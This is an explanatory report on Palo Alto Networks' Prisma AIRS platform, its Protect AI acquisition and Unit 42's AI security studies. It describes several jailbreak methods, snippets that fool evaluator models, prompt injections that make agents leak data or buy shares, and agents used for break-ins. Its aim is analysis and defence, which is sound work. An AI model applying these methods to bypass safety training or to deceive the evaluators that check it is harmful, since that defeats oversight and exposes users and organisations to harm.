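# Palo Alto Networks' Protect AI acquisition, Prisma AIRS and Unit 42's AI research

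## What did Palo Alto Networks buy, and what is Prisma AIRS?

Palo Alto Networks is a cybersecurity company based in Santa Clara, California. It began by selling firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a network, and now also sells cloud security, identity management and software for security operations teams. In April 2025 it launched Prisma AIRS, a platform for securing AI models, applications, agents and data. On the same day it agreed to buy Protect AI, a private company that also worked on AI security.

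The company also runs Unit 42, a group of threat researchers, incident responders and consultants. Unit 42 publishes studies of how attackers operate, including how they attack AI models and agents. It also sells services to clients, responding to breaches and testing their defences. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Palo Alto Networks wrote that the group's research also improves the protections in its products, and it listed two of the group's threat reports under marketing.

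### Some terms

Most of the products and studies concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which generate text in response to a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and Unit 42 calls this training *model alignment*. Elsewhere in AI research, the phrase covers the whole problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to break into a certain kind of safe, but a user could jailbreak it by asking for a scene in a heist novel where one thief teaches another how to do it.

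A *guardrail*, or content filter, sits outside the model and checks what goes in or comes out. A bank might use one to block any chatbot reply that contains an account number. The model and the guardrail can fail separately, so anyone testing an AI product has to make clear which one they measured.

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in a model's input, often in outside content such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its task. It is most dangerous for an *AI agent*, a system in which a model takes actions through tools as well as producing text. A chatbot that reads an email containing such instructions may summarize it badly, while an agent with access to the mailbox may forward the mailbox's contents to a stranger.

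*Automated red teaming* uses software to attack an AI system on its owner's behalf and find weaknesses. A common measure is the *attack success rate*, the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried, so 30 successes in 200 attempts is 15%. Reading thousands of responses by hand is tedious, so testers often use an *evaluator model*, a language model that decides whether a response is harmful or an attack succeeded. If the evaluator judges badly, the success rate will be wrong.

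### The purchase

When Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced the agreement on 28 April, it argued that traditional security tools could not adequately handle the risks of AI applications, and that Protect AI's products and staff would speed up its plans for Prisma AIRS. It gave no price and expected to close the deal by the first quarter of its fiscal 2026, a quarter that ran to the end of October 2025.

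The deal closed well before then, on 22 July. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that day that Ian Swanson, Protect AI's co-founder and chief executive, had become vice president of product for Prisma AIRS, the platform that was about to absorb Protect AI.

Palo Alto Networks later disclosed in its annual report that it paid $634.5 million for Protect AI. Of that, $607.4 million was cash and $27.1 million was stock awards replacing those Protect AI's staff already held. The replacement awards were worth $106.5 million in total, but the company counts the other $79.4 million as pay for future work and excludes it from the price. Including that amount brings the full commitment to about $714 million, partly offset by the $50.5 million in cash that Protect AI held.

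Palo Alto Networks' accounts show roughly what the money bought. The company assigned $70.0 million to Protect AI's developed technology, with an estimated useful life of five years. It assigned $515.8 million to goodwill, the part of a price left after accountants have valued everything they can identify. It attributed the goodwill mainly to Protect AI's workforce and the benefits it expected from building the technology into its own platforms.

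Identified technology made up 11% of the price of Protect AI. High goodwill is normal when a large company buys a young software firm, but the technology share was lower than for three start-ups that Palo Alto Networks bought in 2022 and 2023: Cider Security (14%), Dig Security (18%) and Talon Cyber Security (29%). On these figures, the company paid mostly for people and for what it hoped to do with them. This breakdown of the price was preliminary, and the company had up to twelve months from the closing to revise it.

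Before the deal, Protect AI sold a scanner for model files and a red teaming product. It also maintained LLM Guard, an open-source set of filters for prompts and responses, and ran huntr, a bug bounty programme that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws in AI software. Palo Alto Networks named none of these when it announced the agreement, the closing or the finished integration. In the closing announcement, an executive at Leidos, a government contractor and early Protect AI customer, described the combined offering as model scanning, automated red teaming and runtime protection. Prisma AIRS covers all three. The fate of LLM Guard and huntr is less clear, because a free toolkit and a bounty programme have no obvious counterpart in a commercial platform.

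### The five functions at launch

Palo Alto Networks (2025) presented Prisma AIRS as building on its AI security products from the year before, and listed five functions, including a red teaming agent. It published this list almost three months before it owned Protect AI, so the purchase strengthened functions it was already advertising. They were not yet on sale to every customer, since the company's later count of quarters puts general availability at around August 2025.

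Model scanning inspects a model's files, ideally before anyone runs them. Companies often download models from public repositories, and some file formats can carry executable code alongside the model's weights. That code runs when a program loads (deserialises) the file. The scanner is meant to catch malicious code of this kind, other malicious scripts, and signs of tampering.

Posture management inspects the permissions, data access and platform settings around an AI system, mostly for mistakes by its owner. For example, a support chatbot might log in to a company database with an account that can also read the payroll. Nobody has attacked the chatbot yet, but a successful prompt injection would give an attacker access to salaries as well as order histories.

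AI red teaming tests the application or model by attacking it from outside, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. The company described an agent that runs automated penetration tests, learning and adapting "like a real attacker".

Runtime security is the component that acts as a guardrail on the live application. Among the risks it covers, the company listed prompt injection, malicious code, toxic content, leaks of sensitive data, resource overload and hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. A filter can recognise a card number by its format, but to recognise a hallucination it needs an independent way to check the facts, and the company did not explain in the announcement how the product does this.

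Agent security protects AI agents, including those that employees build with little or no programming, against three threats. In identity impersonation, an attacker or a rogue agent poses as a trusted agent. In memory manipulation, someone plants false information in the notes an agent keeps between sessions, and the agent later acts on it. In tool misuse, someone gets an agent to do harm with a tool it is allowed to use, such as by sending an email or deleting a file.

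### From version 2.0 to the gateway

Prisma AIRS 2.0 came out on 28 October 2025, a little over three months after the Protect AI acquisition closed. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said the integration of Protect AI was complete and presented three upgraded modules.

The model scanner seems to have changed most. At launch its listed targets were tampering, malicious scripts and deserialisation attacks. In version 2.0 it also analysed the model's architecture, looking for poisoned training data and for backdoors in the network's structure, where a particular input can switch on hidden behaviour. It also listed the model's training datasets, licences and software dependencies. The agent module now found and listed every agent in use at a company, including those that staff had set up without approval. The red teaming module ran continuously and had more than 500 specialised attacks, a figure that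 indicates the size of the library but not how often the attacks work or how many are variations on one another.

Version 3.0 followed in March 2026 and focused mostly on agents. According to AI Spectrum India, a trade site whose account reads like company marketing, the platform could now find agents in cloud environments, in online business software and on employees' own machines. It could also map an agent's architecture and scan it for vulnerabilities. Its red teaming for agents simulated attacks suited to the agent's context and recommended runtime policies based on the results. A gateway for agent traffic was still in limited preview, and protection for agents on laptops and other endpoints depended on Palo Alto Networks completing its purchase of another company, Koi.

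Palo Alto Networks also acquired Portkey, a maker of AI gateways, in a deal that closed on 29 May 2026. A gateway is a single point through which a company's AI traffic passes. Palo Alto Networks (2026) said the gateway sends each request to a suitable model, tracks the use of tokens (the units of text that determine the cost of running a model) and inspects the traffic for malicious or unintended behaviour. This inspection is why the gateway is part of Prisma AIRS, since a guardrail can only check what passes through it. Two other acquisitions work with the gateway. Idira, formerly CyberArk, authenticates each agent and limits which tools it may use, and Chronosphere supplies monitoring.

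The newest features continue in this direction. Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS*, an entry in a directory of security tools, lists three from October 2026:

- Guardrails for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools and data. They block hidden instructions in what goes into a tool and redact sensitive data from what comes out.
- Individual identities for agents through Idira, with privilege controls and an audit trail for each agent.
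- Coverage for Anthropic's Claude, which extends to the prompts, responses and tool calls of its coding agent, Claude Code, on developers' machines.

The directory has no lab results yet for Prisma AIRS or any other product it lists, and its editors could not find a public price.

On its earnings call of 18 November, Palo Alto Networks (2026) grouped the functions under five new headings: discovery, risk assessment, protection, governance and observability. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive, said on the same call that the company had built controls against the common attacks on language models, such as prompt injection, but that fixed controls cannot anticipate every scenario an agent might produce. Arora wants to train a second model to supervise the first, and Palo Alto Networks has agreed to buy Applied Compute, which trains open-weight models for businesses, for $4.5 billion in stock,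 about seven times the price of Protect AI. Arora had a reason to emphasize the gap that this purchase would fill, but the admission is still notable because the product is already on sale.

### Customers and revenue

Prisma AIRS has gained customers quickly. Eberly, in *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*, reported more than 100 customers for the quarter that ended in January 2026, more than triple the previous quarter's number. MarketBeat reported more than 300 for the next quarter in *Palo Alto Networks Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. Palo Alto Networks reported over 800 in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 1 September, and more than 1,000 in November.

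The number rose from 300 to 800 in the quarter when the company closed the Portkey deal. Customers who came with Portkey may account for some of the increase.

Prisma AIRS's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at a given moment, passed $100 million in the quarter that ended in July 2026 and had reached nearly $170 million by the November call. Management calls Prisma AIRS the fastest-growing product in the company's history. In November it still made up less than 2% of the $9.73 billion in recurring revenue from what the company calls next-generation security.

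An even split of $170 million a year among 1,000 customers would be at most $170,000 each, but the actual split is probably lopsided. One payments company committed a high seven-figure sum to Prisma AIRS as part of a $53 million contract, and a consulting firm's $46 million contract included the largest Prisma AIRS sale so far. Both bought it along with other Palo Alto Networks products.

Because of these bundles, Palo Alto Networks can gain more from Prisma AIRS than the product's own revenue. The company wants customers to replace many separate security tools with its platforms, and a customer worried about its AI agents is a likely buyer of its other products. Recurring revenue from software firewalls, an older business in which the company includes Prisma AIRS, grew 34% over the year to the November call. The chief financial officer, Dipak Golechha, credited Prisma AIRS with most of the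 acceleration.

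## What has Unit 42 found about jailbreaks and AI agents?

In most of its AI research, Unit 42 tries to jailbreak models or hijack agents in a laboratory. In the second half of 2026, it also published several reports on criminals who use AI agents to break into ordinary networks.

### Two jailbreaks from 2024

Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight* describes a jailbreak of the same name that hides a forbidden topic among harmless ones in a request for a story. The researchers wrote 40 unsafe topics, made five versions of the attack for each, and ran every version five times on eight unnamed models, for a total of 8,000 cases. They switched off the content filters, so they tested only the refusals trained into the models. An evaluator model scored each response from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and for quality (relevance and detail), and an attempt counted as a success if both scores were at least 3. The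 unsafe requests succeeded 5.8% of the time when sent directly and 64.6% of the time with the jailbreak.

The researchers chose their evaluator model based on other groups' tests of such models. They recommended using content filters and writing system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) that set clear limits on what an application may discuss. They thought language models were unlikely ever to be completely immune to jailbreaks.

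In Bad Likert Judge, which followed at the end of 2024, an attacker asks a model to grade harmful text and then to write examples of each grade. Unit 42 tested 1,440 cases on six unnamed models, in eight categories that include hate, malware and system prompt leaks. The models are out of date, but the study is still useful for learning how to read success rates, because Unit 42 published enough detail for readers to check the headline figures.

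### Checking the figures in Bad Likert Judge

This time the researchers checked their evaluator against human scores. Its precision was 0.85, so about 15 of every 100 successes it counted were errors. Its recall was 0.83, so it missed about 17 of every 100 real successes.

These mistakes nearly cancel in the total. If the evaluator counts 100 successes, about 85 are real, and if those 85 are 83% of all real successes, the true total is about 102 (100 × 0.85 / 0.83). The overall rate can therefore be roughly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. This assumes that the responses in the experiment resembled the hand-scored ones, and the mistakes may not cancel for a single model or category.

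The reported increase is harder to accept. Unit 42 wrote in the summary that the jailbreak raised the success rate by more than 60% on average, but in the body it gave the rise as over 75 percentage points. The estimates below use the results by category as a rough check. They leave out system prompt leakage, which rose on only one model and which the overview chart also seems to omit.

| Model | Direct request | With Bad Likert Judge | Rise in percentage points |
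|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 78% | 78 |
| 2 | 1% | 82% | 81 |
| 3 | 4% | 83% | 79 |
| 4 | 3% | 85% | 82 |
| 5 | 6% | 37% | 31 |
| 6 | 59% | 88% | 29 |
| Average | 12% | 75% | 63 |

The average success rate with the jailbreak is 75%, a rise of about 63 points. The researchers probably confused the two figures in the body of the post. The summary is right if "60%" means percentage points.

The researchers then repeated the attacks with filters on both prompts and responses, using every filter their AI services offered at its strongest setting. They reported that the success rate fell by an average of 89.2 percentage points, which is impossible because the highest unfiltered rate in their chart was 87.6%. The figure can only be a relative reduction, meaning that the filters stopped about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That would cut the average success rate from 75% to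 about 8%.

This is still a good result for filters, and Unit 42 recommended them as the best practice. But it didn't report how often the same settings block harmless requests, and a filter that blocked every request would have scored 100%. Unit 42 has since compared the guardrails of three platforms.

### Consumer products, DeepSeek and newer models

Around the same time, Unit 42 tested finished products for *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*. Researchers manually attacked 17 consumer AI services and judged the responses by hand, with data running to November 2024. When the goal was harmful content, Bad Likert Judge succeeded 45.9% of the time, well below the 75% on bare models. The products may have their own filters, but the prompts and judging also differed, so it is hard to say what caused the gap.

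The old trick of telling a model to adopt an unrestricted persona worked less than 10% of the time, and attempts to extract training data or personal information almost always failed. Unit 42 concluded that attacks spread over several messages are generally better at producing harmful content. However, the study's most effective method was a single message that wrapped the request in a story, with success rates from 52.1% to 73.9%. The single-message average was low because it included several tricks that rarely work any more. Unit 42 acknowledged that its comparison was biased because it had picked the two strongest multi-message methods but a much wider range of single-message ones.

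In January 2025 the group turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose open models had just become popular. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* describes tests of Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge and Crescendo, an older method that escalates gradually from innocent questions. All three produced harmful output, including malicious code and instructions for an incendiary device. The researchers reported high bypass rates but published only examples, so readers can't compare DeepSeek with the models in the earlier studies. They also tested only one distilled model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, and assumed the web version would behave the same. They mainly advised companies to monitor which AI services employees use.

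For newer models, the broadest tests come from Cisco, a competitor in AI security. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, depending on the model. Conley and Chang (2026) then tried 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They reported success rates of 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks and 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts. The models ranked in a different order on the two types of attack.

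Jailbreaks worked on every flagship model in Cisco's May 2026 test, but the best model resisted more than 90% of multi-turn attacks. Results varied so widely between models that an average success rate like Deceptive Delight's 65% is a poor guide to any particular model.

### Reworded prompts and manipulated evaluators

Unit 42 later studied automated attacks in *Open, Closed and Broken*, published in March 2026. The researchers used software to reword forbidden questions about four weapons, producing 100 versions of each. They tried the versions on three models that answer questions and on one open-source content filter, which only labels a prompt as harmful or harmless. The models and the filter all came out in 2024 or 2025. The table gives the number of versions, out of 100, that got through.

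| Target | Bomb | Napalm | Ordnance | Torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 5 | 16 | 8 | 90 |
| Open model 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Open model 2 | 20 | 63 | 24 | 75 |
| Open-source content filter | 98 | 99 | 97 | 98 |

The closed model appears fairly safe when tested only with the word "bomb", but very unsafe when tested with "torpedo". This may be because the general make-up of a torpedo is the kind of information found in an encyclopaedia. A version counted as successful if the chatbot's answer contained information about the explosive's ingredients, so a harmless overview could qualify.

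The filter's row isn't directly comparable with the others, because Unit 42 counted a failure whenever the filter labelled a prompt harmless, even if the prompt couldn't have produced a harmful answer. Automatic rewording can turn a question into nonsense, and Unit 42 described no check for this. Even so, a filter that passes at least 97% of reworded weapons questions offers little protection on its own. This result is compatible with the 89% reduction in Bad Likert Judge, where the researchers had switched on every filter that commercial services offered. The advice to "use a content filter" is incomplete, since so much depends on which filter is used.

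Even a low success rate poses a risk when an attacker can automate attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Unit 42 had seen comparable rates in 2024 when it tested an earlier release from the same model family. It cautioned that this was not a controlled comparison, but the similarity is weak evidence that progress against this kind of attack has been slow.

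The researchers advised companies not to treat the model as a security boundary. They recommended giving each application a narrow scope, combining several controls, checking outputs as well as inputs, and repeating the attacks whenever the model, the prompts or the filters change.

Evaluator models are another weak point, since many guardrails and red teaming tools depend on them. Unit 42's *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, also from March 2026, describes a tool called AdvJudge-Zero, which finds short, innocent-looking snippets of text that change an evaluator's verdict from "no" to "yes". The researchers reported a 99% success rate across several kinds of widely used model, including specialised evaluators. They proposed retraining evaluators on the examples that fool them, which they said could bring the rate close to zero.

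They didn't break down the 99% figure. A paper on the same tool by three Palo Alto Networks researchers, *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), has detailed results, but these are narrower than the post suggests. The researchers tested whether evaluators would accept wrong answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, and left safety filtering to future work.

The snippets got six general-purpose models, acting as evaluators, to accept between 95% and nearly 100% of the wrong answers they had previously rejected, averaged across the models. Li and colleagues used sets of up to 70 snippets, and the rate appears to count an answer if any snippet in the set worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Only one of four models built specially for evaluation failed badly. Another accepted fewer than 4% of the wrong answers on every set of questions, and the remaining two accepted between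 2% and 11%. However, the snippets for this test came from searches on the general-purpose models, and searching on the specialised ones might have found better attacks.

The evidence for retraining is promising but limited. Li and colleagues retrained the weakest evaluator, and its error rate on mathematics fell from 96–99% to 2–6%, with no loss in its ability to recognise correct answers. They drew the test examples from the same stock of snippets as the training examples, so it is unclear how well the retrained model would perform against snippets from a new search.

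### Laboratory attacks on agents

Most of Unit 42's agent studies are demonstrations in which researchers build or choose a system and show that an attack on it works. These studies establish that such an attack is possible, but not how often one would happen.

In October 2025, Unit 42 built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making AI agents, and showed that a malicious web page could plant instructions in the assistant's long-term memory. When the user came back days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker. The researchers had left Bedrock's guardrails off. Amazon replied that customers can easily prevent such attacks by turning them on. Unit 42 agreed that the built-in protections can stop this attack and did not consider it a flaw in the platform.

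The same month, Unit 42 published a study of communication between agents, in which a malicious research assistant inserted extra instructions into its conversation with a financial assistant. In one demonstration the financial assistant revealed its configuration and the user's conversation history, and in another it bought 10 shares the user had not asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the final answer to the original question. Unit 42 had not seen criminals use this attack. It recommended that a person approve every sensitive action through a separate channel that the model cannot influence.

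Connecting agents to tools carries a similar risk. The Model Context Protocol's sampling feature lets an outside tool server request text from the agent's model. Unit 42 found that sampling relies on implicit trust and lacks strong built-in controls, and demonstrated three attacks on an unnamed coding assistant. One of the attacks used up the victim's AI computing quota.

In *Cracks in the Bedrock*, Hadad (2026) examined AgentCore, Amazon's platform for building and running agents. Its agents can run code in a sandbox that is supposed to have no access to the outside network, but Hadad found a way to send data out and receive data back. He also reported a weakness that could have exposed credentials, and Amazon made fixes after he disclosed it.

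In a second part, Hadad looked at permissions. AgentCore's starter toolkit created permissions so broad that any agent could read and corrupt every other agent's memory, as the security vendor SecureW2 explained in *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*. Amazon answered that these automatic roles "should never be used in a production system". Customers can avoid the problem by giving each agent only the access it needs, but they have to know that the starter settings don't do this. Unit 42 also studied Bedrock applications in which several agents cooperate, and found that cooperation gives an attacker more ways in.

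In March 2026, Unit 42 reported in *Fooling AI Agents* that it had found prompt injections against AI agents on real web pages.

### Criminals who use agents

The reports from late 2026 describe attacks made *with* AI on companies and other organisations. The victims had ordinary networks, websites and databases. They did not have to be using AI themselves to be attacked, and a guardrail on a victim's chatbot would not have stopped these intruders.

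Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reported Unit 42's general warning in August that organisations were unprepared for attacks by AI agents. Within a week, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, described an intruder who used autonomous agents to breach a company network within hours. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, reported that the attack took under 10 hours and would normally have taken weeks.

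In October, Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) described a criminal who jailbroke an AI model and used it to help steal credentials, plan phone fraud and copy databases. In November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reported on intruders who used Cairn, an open-source agent framework.

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) covered a larger set of cases later that month. According to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), these included more than 10 campaigns between July and September 2026 against targets in government, logistics, education and other sectors. In one campaign, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or about one every ten seconds. Another lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands.

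In all of these campaigns, the attackers began with a familiar method, planting a web shell (a small program that gives remote control of a server) through a vulnerable web application. The agents took over after that, so fixing the application would have kept them out. The agents also left traces that can help investigators, such as section headings and notes on their reasoning in the scripts they wrote.

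Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Google's incident response firm Mandiant, describes other intruders who used agent frameworks and advises organisations on how to respond to break-ins at that speed.

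## How does the research reach Prisma AIRS and its automated red teaming?

If Prisma AIRS uses Unit 42's jailbreaks at all, it most likely does so in the red teaming module, because someone would only have to add them to a list of attacks.

### Connecting a system and attacking it

Palo Alto Networks explains the module in three guides: *Get Started with Prisma AIRS AI Red Teaming*, *Start a Scan* and *Reports*. A customer first connects the *target*, which is the model, application or agent it wants to test. Palo Alto Networks provides ready-made connections for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face, Databricks and AWS Bedrock, and the module can also reach a system through an ordinary programming interface. After an airline connects an agent that looks up bookings and issues refunds, for example, the module sends the agent messages much as a passenger would.

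Since April 2026, Palo Alto Networks has labelled every test request so that the customer's security staff can tell it from a real attack. The airline's filters have to treat labelled and unlabelled requests alike, or the test won't measure the system that passengers use.

Before the attacks, the module can profile the target by asking about its purpose, tools and limits. This step is optional, but the company warns that a scan without it may miss weaknesses specific to the target. The customer then chooses one of three kinds of scan:

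- An attack library scan sends stored prompts. They test security, safety, compliance with published standards and risks to the brand, such as the airline's agent recommending a rival.
- An agent scan uses a language model that writes attacks for the particular target, reads the responses and changes its approach.
- A custom scan sends prompts that the customer has supplied.

Stored attacks make it easy to compare two versions of the airline's agent, provided the library hasn't changed in between (the company updates it every two weeks). Unlike a stored prompt, the attacking agent can exploit the airline's own refund rules if it has learned about them from the profile. It pursues up to ten goals in a scan, such as getting a refund for another passenger's ticket. It starts with simple techniques and moves on to more sophisticated ones.

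If the target can hold a conversation, the attacking agent can also use two strategies that take several messages. One is Crescendo, the gradual escalation that Unit 42 tried on DeepSeek. The other, GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), probes what the target allows, then combines several techniques in one conversation. With these strategies switched on, the agent runs six attacks in parallel for each goal and makes up to ten attempts in each, for a maximum of 60 attempts per goal and 600 per scan.

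### From responses to a score

An evaluator model labels each attack a success or failure and generates an explanation. The report gives the attack success rate, a risk score from 0 to 100, and the successful prompts with the target's responses. In a library scan, the risk score depends on how many attacks succeeded and how severe they were. In an agent scan, it depends on how many goals the attacker achieved and how sophisticated its techniques had to be.

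The module sends each stored prompt several times, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Palo Alto Networks counts a prompt as one success if one or more tries work, so the success rate is usually higher than the chance that a single try will work. For example, a prompt that works one time in ten would have a 41% chance of counting as a success if the module sent it five times (1 − 0.9⁵).

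If the airline runs 500 attacks, about the number that version 2.0 advertised, and the evaluator marks 40 as successful, the success rate is 8%. Palo Alto Networks acknowledged in its *New Features* (2026) notes for August that the evaluator can count a failed attack as a success or miss a successful one.

If 15% of the 40 successes are wrong, 6 of them were really failures and the true rate is 6.8%. But the evaluator may also have missed successes among the 460 attacks it marked as failures, where even a small share of mistakes would make a difference.

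| Mistakes by the evaluator | Real successes | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 8.0% |
| 15% of the successes | 34 | 6.8% |
| 15% of the successes and 2% of the failures | 43 | 8.6% |
| 15% of all verdicts | 103 | 20.6% |

The 15% matches the share of false successes Unit 42 measured for its own evaluator in Bad Likert Judge. The guides give no error rate for the module's evaluator, so customers have to check a sample of verdicts themselves.

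Since August 2026, customers have been able to correct verdicts and recalculate the scores. The downloaded report keeps the original verdict and records who changed it and when, which is sensible because customers may be tempted to improve their own scores.

Missed successes are harder to find than false ones. The main table in a library report lists only the prompts that worked at least once, so a reviewer would have to look for missed successes in the downloadable spreadsheet, which contains every attempt. The evaluator also uses corrections as feedback in later scans of the same target. If the airline corrects only false successes, the evaluator could become too lenient toward the target.

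Attacks that end in an error don't count toward the total. If the airline's guardrail blocked 100 of the 500 attacks and the module recorded those blocks as errors, the same 40 successes would be divided by 400. The attack success rate would rise from 8% to 10%, a worse score, even though the guardrail had made the agent safer.

### Why a low rate doesn't prove safety

Even a success rate of 8% means that about 40 of the attacks worked, and an intruder needs only one. The average can also hide a serious weakness. The documentation for Prisma AIRS CLI, an unofficial command-line tool, includes a sample report that rates an application as low risk, with a score of 2.76 out of 100. In the same report, 5 of 72 attempts to get the application to generate malware succeeded.

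Even an attack success rate of zero would show only that the target resisted the attacks in the scan. An attacker will try something else when those fail. In Unit 42's tests, the Deceptive Delight jailbreak worked about 11 times as often as asking directly, so a scan with only direct requests would have made the same models look fairly safe.

An agent scan is closer to a real attack because it adapts, but it stops after a fixed number of goals and attempts, and the language model behind it limits the attacks it can devise. The module is therefore better at finding weaknesses than at showing that none exist.

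### From results to runtime rules

The report also recommends fixes, a feature that Palo Alto Networks introduced in January 2026. Some are settings for the platform's runtime security, while others are more general, such as giving an agent fewer permissions. For example, if the airline's agent had revealed other passengers' details, the report might recommend a filter for personal data.

The customer can enforce such rules with Palo Alto Networks' firewall, which inspects an AI application's network traffic, or with its programming interface, through which the application can submit prompts and responses for checking. The guides present the runtime rules as suggestions, so someone at the airline still has to decide which ones to adopt. That person should then run the scan again and check that passengers can still get ordinary refunds.

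### Where the module came from

Before Palo Alto Networks owned Protect AI, it had a portfolio of AI security products called Secure AI by Design and was advertising a red teaming agent for Prisma AIRS. But the launch announcement described that agent in only two sentences, with no details of how it worked.

Protect AI's red teaming product, Recon, is much better documented. The Protect AI product page *Deploy LLM applications securely, and with confidence* describes an attack library combined with an attacking agent, and customers could add their own goals and attacks. The current module has the same basic design. Recon began as SydeBox, a product of another start-up, SydeLabs. Protect AI renamed it when it bought SydeLabs in 2024.

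The timing also points to Recon. Protect AI was still publishing posts about Recon under its own name in August 2025, according to its blog index *Posts from 2025*. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025) dates the release of the automated red teaming module to October, the month the company announced it had finished integrating Protect AI. SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks introduces Prisma AIRS 2.0, Cortex Cloud 2.0 and AgentiX* (2025) describes version 2.0 as an expansion of the platform with Protect AI's technology.

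At least one member of the original team seems to have moved with the product. A SydeLabs post lists Sailesh Mishra among the people behind the company's autonomous red teaming agent. Mishra later co-wrote three posts about AI red teaming for the Palo Alto Networks blog.

The size of the attack library is weaker evidence. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Recon had 450 simulated attacks in April 2025, close to the 500 in Prisma AIRS 2.0, but Protect AI's product page advertised more than 20,000 known vulnerabilities. The 450 and the 20,000 probably count different things, such as kinds of attack and individual prompts.

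Together, the design, dates and staff suggest that Recon is the basis of the current module. It is less clear what happened to the agent that Palo Alto Networks advertised in April. The company may have merged it with Recon or replaced it.

### Did Unit 42's attacks enter the product?

The red teaming guides and the release notes for October 2025, April 2026 and August 2026 contain no record of a particular Unit 42 attack, or a way of detecting one, being added to Prisma AIRS. Such a record would be the best evidence that the research reaches the product.

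The closest thing to a documented link is a general credit in Palo Alto Networks' *Identify AI System Risks with AI Red Teaming*, which attributes the red teaming module's 50 or more techniques and 500 or more attack scenarios to red teaming specialists and over 18,000 researchers "from Unit 42 and Huntr communities". Huntr is the bug bounty programme that came with Protect AI. The product page *AI Red Teaming* also credits both groups.

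Nearly all of those 18,000 people must belong to Huntr, because Swanson (2025), in *Prisma AIRS 2.0 Is Powering the Next Wave of Secure AI Innovation*, gave the same figure for Huntr alone. Unit 42 could still have contributed a lot, since a few full-time researchers may find more than thousands of occasional contributors, but the figure doesn't show that it did. For the platform's model scanner, Swanson credited Huntr and WildFire, the company's malware analysis service, and did not mention Unit 42.

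The company also says its fortnightly library updates draw on academic research, internal threat research and the bug bounty community. The internal research presumably includes Unit 42's, although other researchers at the company also study AI attacks.

The two strategies that the guides name are Crescendo, which researchers at Microsoft published, and GOAT, which researchers at Meta published. Unit 42's Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge both need at least two messages. According to the product page, support for multi-turn attacks dates to February 2026, more than a year after Unit 42 published the two jailbreaks. Unless the module had some earlier way to run a conversation, it couldn't have used either one in its published form before then.

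Both jailbreaks may well be in the library now, but that alone would not show a special link between Unit 42 and the product, because any competitor could have copied them from the same public posts. Palo Alto Networks also shared both studies directly with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that use each other's findings to protect their customers.

Palo Alto Networks added a test for memory poisoning in August 2026, the closest match in subject to Unit 42's research. The module gives an agent false information in conversation and checks whether the agent relies on it in a later session. If the attack works, the customer has to remove the false information by hand. Unit 42 had shown in October 2025 that a malicious web page could plant instructions in an agent's memory.

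Unit 42 may have influenced the test, but the published record doesn't show whether the study led to it. Palo Alto Networks had already listed memory manipulation among the threats to agents in April 2025, six months before the study came out. The release note for the test doesn't mention Unit 42, and the test works through ordinary conversation instead of a web page.

### Shared staff, services and product boxes

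The product blog's posts on red teaming from October 2025 to January 2026 share no authors with the Unit 42 posts by Hadad and by Cruz and colleagues. Shared authors would show that the two groups work together, though they would be weaker evidence than a documented transfer of research. The comparison is small, and a researcher can help a product team without signing its blog posts.

Unit 42's posts are more clearly connected to the group's own paid services. The table lists what five of the posts promote, in the text or in a "Related Products" box near the top of the page.

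| Unit 42 post | Year | Where | Promotions include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive Delight | 2024 | Text | Unit 42 Incident Response |
| Bad Likert Judge | 2024 | Text | Unit 42 Incident Response |
| Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products | 2025 | Text | Unit 42 AI Security Assessment; Unit 42 Incident Response |
| Cracks in the Bedrock | 2026 | Product box | Cortex; Cortex Cloud; Unit 42 AI Security Assessment; Unit 42 Cloud Security Assessment; Unit 42 Incident Response |
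| An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack | 2026 | Product box | Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense; Unit 42 Incident Response |

Neither of the 2026 product boxes includes Prisma AIRS, even though Hadad's post is about a platform for building AI agents. The two 2024 studies came out before Palo Alto Networks introduced the name. The company could have promoted its earlier AI security products in those studies, but the text of Deceptive Delight recommends content filters in general and doesn't name any of the products.

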